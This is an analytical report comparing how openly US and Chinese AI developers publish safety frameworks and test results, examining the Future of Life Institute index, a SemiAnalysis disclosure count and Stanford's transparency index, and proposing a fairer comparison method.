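| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
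| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, signatures on voluntary codes, positions on legislation |

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the only reviewer who works in China. Each reviewer gave each company one grade per domain and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Grades were converted to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains, so a company's safety framework made up a sixth of its overall score.

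| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

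The five US companies average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the US lead, since Meta and xAI average just under 1.0. Of the three companies that received failing grades, one is from the United States, one from China and one from Europe.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, the forum post that proposed making company frameworks part of Chinese emergency law, claimed that all of China's frontier companies had worse safety and transparency practices "than even xAI". The Institute's December 2025 scores were consistent with this, placing xAI above all three Chinese companies. By July, xAI had fallen below Z.ai and Alibaba, whose scores had also dropped, but by less. Changes in the grading may explain some of this movement, because the Institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and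 military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

### Why Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI

xAI has a safety framework, and in June Z.ai and Alibaba had none. Their grades in each domain show how they still came out ahead:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
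| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D |

Z.ai has a better letter grade than xAI in only one domain, current harms, where Z.ai received a C- and xAI an F. Z.ai's overall score is 0.23 higher, which is 1.38 points summed over the six domains. On the Institute's scale, a C- is at least 1.7 and an F is below 0.7, so current harms accounts for more than 1.0 of those 1.38 points. Reviewers gave xAI an F partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

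That is a good reason to give xAI a low safety grade, but it is irrelevant to whether Z.ai is more transparent. The two companies have the same grade for information sharing, and xAI scores slightly higher on frameworks. The overall ranking mostly reflects a judgement about harm rather than transparency.

The averaging also limits how much a new framework can change a company's rank. DeepSeek published its policy six months to the day after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, and no later edition of the index had come to light by early December 2026. Suppose the reviewers had seen the policy and given it a C-, the grade they gave Meta's. DeepSeek's score for frameworks would have risen by less than 2.0 points, and its overall score by less than a sixth of that:

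0.47 + 2.0 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.80

DeepSeek would still have ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which had published a framework.

### How the reviewers treated Chinese regulation

Because Chinese companies work under different rules, the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules for each domain. It warned them that a fair comparison was difficult. US companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often follow government standards and draft laws that do not yet bind them, and it is not obvious which of these a company is more likely to keep to. The Institute added that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what regulators there expect.

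The reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for this environment but did not treat it as the companies' own achievement. The Institute wrote that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". The reviewers also criticised Z.ai for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, and described complete deference to official guidance as "complete passivity". The Institute printed identical comments for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

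The same national rules apply to Z.ai and DeepSeek, so regulation can't explain why Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. The reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's framework grades slightly because both companies had dedicated safety teams. They also credited Z.ai for preparing for incidents, and Alibaba for better benchmark results than they had expected and for disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave.

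Whether deferring to national rules deserves criticism depends on what those rules cover. The Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks, so a company that only follows the rules has little guidance on them. The panel also criticised the American approach, faulting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

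The Institute's survey gives another advantage to companies that cooperate. In April, the Institute sent 35 questions to each of nine companies, and five, including Z.ai, answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the survey as a supplement to public evidence, but answering it is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. A company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator and leaves the reviewers with less evidence on the others. This affected xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

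### Counting safety results release by release

The SemiAnalysis count of October 2026 covers only what companies published, which makes it narrower and, in one respect, easier to interpret. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

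A safety result counted as a disclosure only if it was specific and tied to a named model. The Indian Express lists the qualifying subjects as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. A general claim that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count. The Arab48 news article *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, and accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion.

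| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A matched safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither of the other outcomes | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

None of the press accounts explains the remaining 13 releases. Their developers may have published safety information that was too general to count, or a result that the researchers could not match to a particular version. Even if all 13 counted as disclosures, the share would rise only to 5.1%.

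The definition covers a broad range of subjects, so a test of whether a chatbot swears counts as much as a test of whether it can help make a pathogen. DeepSeek published results for R1 eight months after releasing the model, and they covered content more than dangerous abilities, but they would still qualify as a disclosure after launch. The share of releases with published results on severe risks is therefore at most 3.6%.

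SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches, but this can't be compared with a percentage of all releases. A US count under the same rules would have to include research models, small variants and everything released since 2021. It would probably be higher than 3.6% but well below 100%.

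#### The number of releases

The percentage depends heavily on how many models a company releases. Suppose one company tests its flagship model, publishes the results, and releases the model with 19 smaller variants it has not tested. A second company does the same work on its own flagship and releases nothing else.

| | Company with variants | Company with one model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
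| Releases | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Releases with results | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of releases | 5% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Share of flagships | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both companies disclosed the same amount about their best model, yet one scores 5% and the other 100%. The combined figure is also low because most of the releases come from the company that scores 5%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, since companies name versions and sizes differently. One company might list four sizes of a model as four releases, while another might list them as one.

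Variants should still be counted. A small model that anyone can download may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the flagship it came from, and the flagship's results would not show this. SemiAnalysis therefore had a sound reason not to extend a flagship's results to its variants. The share of flagships and the share of all releases are both worth knowing, as long as readers don't confuse them.

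SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on the number of small variants. The releases after 15 September do not clearly overturn it either, because Moonshot published scores only for hacking and Alibaba published a general conclusion without scores.

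### Stanford's index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models first published its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. The index measures how openly companies describe the making of their models, including where the data came from and who was paid to produce it. A company gets one point for each question it answers adequately in public and none otherwise.

On the first 15 questions, all about data, DeepSeek earned four points. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the evidence for each score:

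| What Stanford asks | DeepSeek's points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the program that collects web pages, and how sites can opt out | 0 of 1 | DeepSeek did not name it, and a question on its GitHub page went unanswered |
| The pay, location and protection of people who produce data | 0 of 1 | No information |
| The source and purpose of data generated by AI | 2 of 2 | DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains both |
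| The methods used to filter data, and their purpose | 2 of 2 | DeepSeek describes its filters in general terms |
| How the company carries out each method | 0 of 1 | The same general description |

Companies earn these points for candour more than for good conduct. A company can earn the point on data workers by admitting that it does not know how they are treated. It could also get full marks on all 15 questions without testing a model for dangerous abilities. The scores are useful to anyone interested in copyright or labour, but they are only distantly related to whether a company has a safety framework.

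DeepSeek earned two of its four points for a passage about data filters that matches the explanation of its models on its own website. That explanation is consistent with a Chinese rule that requires telling users how an algorithm works, so the rule may have made DeepSeek look more transparent in an American index. Chinese regulation sometimes leads companies to publish information, but in this case the information covers a different subject from safety frameworks.

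### Missed documents and Western yardsticks

A comparison across countries can go wrong at the search stage, because researchers may find documents in one language more easily than in another. Suppose half of American developers and half of Chinese developers publish a safety policy, and a team finds 90% of the English policies but 60% of the Chinese ones. The team would report that 45% of American developers and 30% of Chinese developers publish a policy, although the true rates are equal.

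The Future of Life Institute tried to limit this kind of error by using the same search procedure and standard of evidence for every company. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that a missing result means only that its researchers did not find one in the material they examined. But language is unlikely to account for the main findings. Even if SemiAnalysis had missed half of the published results, the true share would be only about 7%.

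The choice of indicators may matter more. Five of the Institute's ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. They ask whether a company has:

- reported to the G7 group of countries under its Hiroshima process on AI
- signed the EU's code of practice
- kept the Seoul commitments
- answered the Institute's survey
- endorsed a statement of October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence

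China is not a member of the G7, and none of the five indicators covers a Chinese scheme, so a company would gain nothing on them by keeping every promise it made to China's AI Industry Alliance. Reviewers gave Chinese companies a little credit for signed commitments under safety frameworks, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

Publishing a model's weights is the most visible way in which many Chinese developers are open, but it is not among the ten indicators for information sharing. Elsewhere the Institute asks whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which a developer of open-weight models can hardly do. This is a reasonable question about safety, but it means a developer can lose credit for publishing weights without gaining any for the scrutiny that publication allows.

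These objections apply mainly to the promises that the Institute counts, and much less to the dangers. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is as relevant in China as in the United States, and China's own AI Safety Governance Framework discusses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A Chinese company could fairly object to losing credit over a G7 questionnaire, but its objection would be weaker if it lost credit for publishing no test of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

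### Private reports and private tests

Comparisons based on public documents leave out what companies tell regulators. Chinese developers send security assessments to the state, and European law will also lead some developers to tell the AI Office more than they publish. A company that gave a regulator a thorough report could score the same as one that had done nothing. As more American companies report to European regulators, this omission will affect their scores too.

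Some safety test results may be published outside model cards. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. If it did, the results might appear on its website and not in any model card, where SemiAnalysis would have looked.

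A company that publishes no tests may still have tested its models in private. Baptista allows for this when reporting the SemiAnalysis figures in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. The forum post on emergency response mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release but doesn't say so. That claim may well come from the September 2025 press report, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

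The reply rebuts the claim that DeepSeek did not test its models, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek tested them well. The same argument could be used to excuse xAI, Mistral or any other company that publishes little, so it can't show that Chinese companies in particular deserve more trust than their scores suggest. Customers and foreign governments can't use results they haven't seen to decide whether to rely on a model.

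The Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a careless company from a careful but secretive one, because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify most of what companies publish, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Outsiders can also test the models themselves, as CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI for the US government, did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such tests provide evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards even if the developer has published nothing. But they cannot show what the developer knew before release, or whether it would have held the model back if the results had been worse. A US agency also has a national interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, so a similar test by an agency in a third country would add some assurance.

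### Published promises and actual conduct

Publishing a framework can also make a company look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to deployment decisions, which makes those thresholds "effectively non-binding". A simple count of published frameworks would still include xAI alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta's whistleblowing policy is an example outside safety frameworks. Reviewers thought its quality was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Alibaba had a similar mismatch between policy and conduct. Reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported sexual assault. In both cases, comparing the policies alone would have missed the evidence about conduct, which came from other sources.

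Even the leading companies mostly evaluate the safety of their own models. The Institute found almost no genuinely independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use, and it said those tests finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time. Such transparency is valuable, but it can also mislead, because OpenAI drew criticism for a practice that other companies may share but have not revealed.

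Companies that publish more expose more of their problems to criticism, so a secretive company may be rated better than it deserves if reviewers grade on the problems they can see. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some reviewers noted this in their favour, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

### A like-for-like comparison

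A fair comparison would choose developers and models the same way in both countries and assess published results, private work and conduct separately.

| Choice | In existing comparisons | A fairer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The Institute grades five US companies and three Chinese ones; SemiAnalysis covers only Chinese ones | The five developers in each country with the strongest models on a given date |
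| Models | SemiAnalysis gives every release equal weight | Each developer's best open-weight and best closed model, with smaller variants counted separately |
| Period | SemiAnalysis goes back to 2021 | Models released in the same 12 months |
| Results | A toxicity score can count as much as a test for biological risk | Separate entries for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, each with a described test and a result |
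| Timing | SemiAnalysis distinguishes results available by launch from later ones | The same distinction for both countries, with a second check after 90 days |
| Search | The Institute uses one procedure for all companies | Fluent readers of Chinese and English search separately, and each developer can point out missing documents |

Comparing open-weight models with each other is especially important because they need different tests from closed ones. If most of the Chinese models in a comparison are open-weight and most of the American ones are closed, the result will partly reflect that difference rather than differences between the countries.

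Comparisons should list unpublished tests in a separate column and count a test only if a regulator or an independent auditor confirms that it took place. The regulator or auditor would not have to publish the score, only state that they had seen a test for biological risks on the released version of the model and that the company had finished it before the release. A Chinese company could then get credit for a confidential report without asking outsiders to take its word for it.

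The comparison also needs a column for whether developers keep their promises. For each developer with a framework, the researchers would pick a promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing a summary of results with each new model, and see whether the developer kept it at the next release. They would leave the column blank for developers without a framework, rather than mark them as having failed.

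Suppose a developer in California publishes tests for all three dangers but releases a model before finishing an assessment that its framework requires. Suppose also that a developer in Hangzhou publishes a test only for cyberattacks, but an auditor confirms that it also tested for the other two dangers, and the developer has followed its own rule about releases.

| | California | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
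| Published tests, of three dangers | 3 | 1 |
| Tests published or confirmed, of three dangers | 3 | 3 |
| Kept the promise that researchers checked | No | Yes |

The Californian company is clearly more transparent, but the Hangzhou company has a better record of following its own policy. Neither result shows whose model is safer, because that would require outside tests of both models. Averaging the columns into one score would hide these differences, just as the Institute's overall scores don't show why Z.ai ranks above xAI.

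The small number of companies would still be a problem. Suppose six of ten developers, five American and five Chinese, published their results. If nationality made no difference, at least four of the six would be American about 26% of the time, so a gap of four to two would be weak evidence of a national difference. Researchers could learn more by repeating the comparison every year with the same rules, and by watching what happens when a developer such as DeepSeek adopts a framework while its closest rivals do not.
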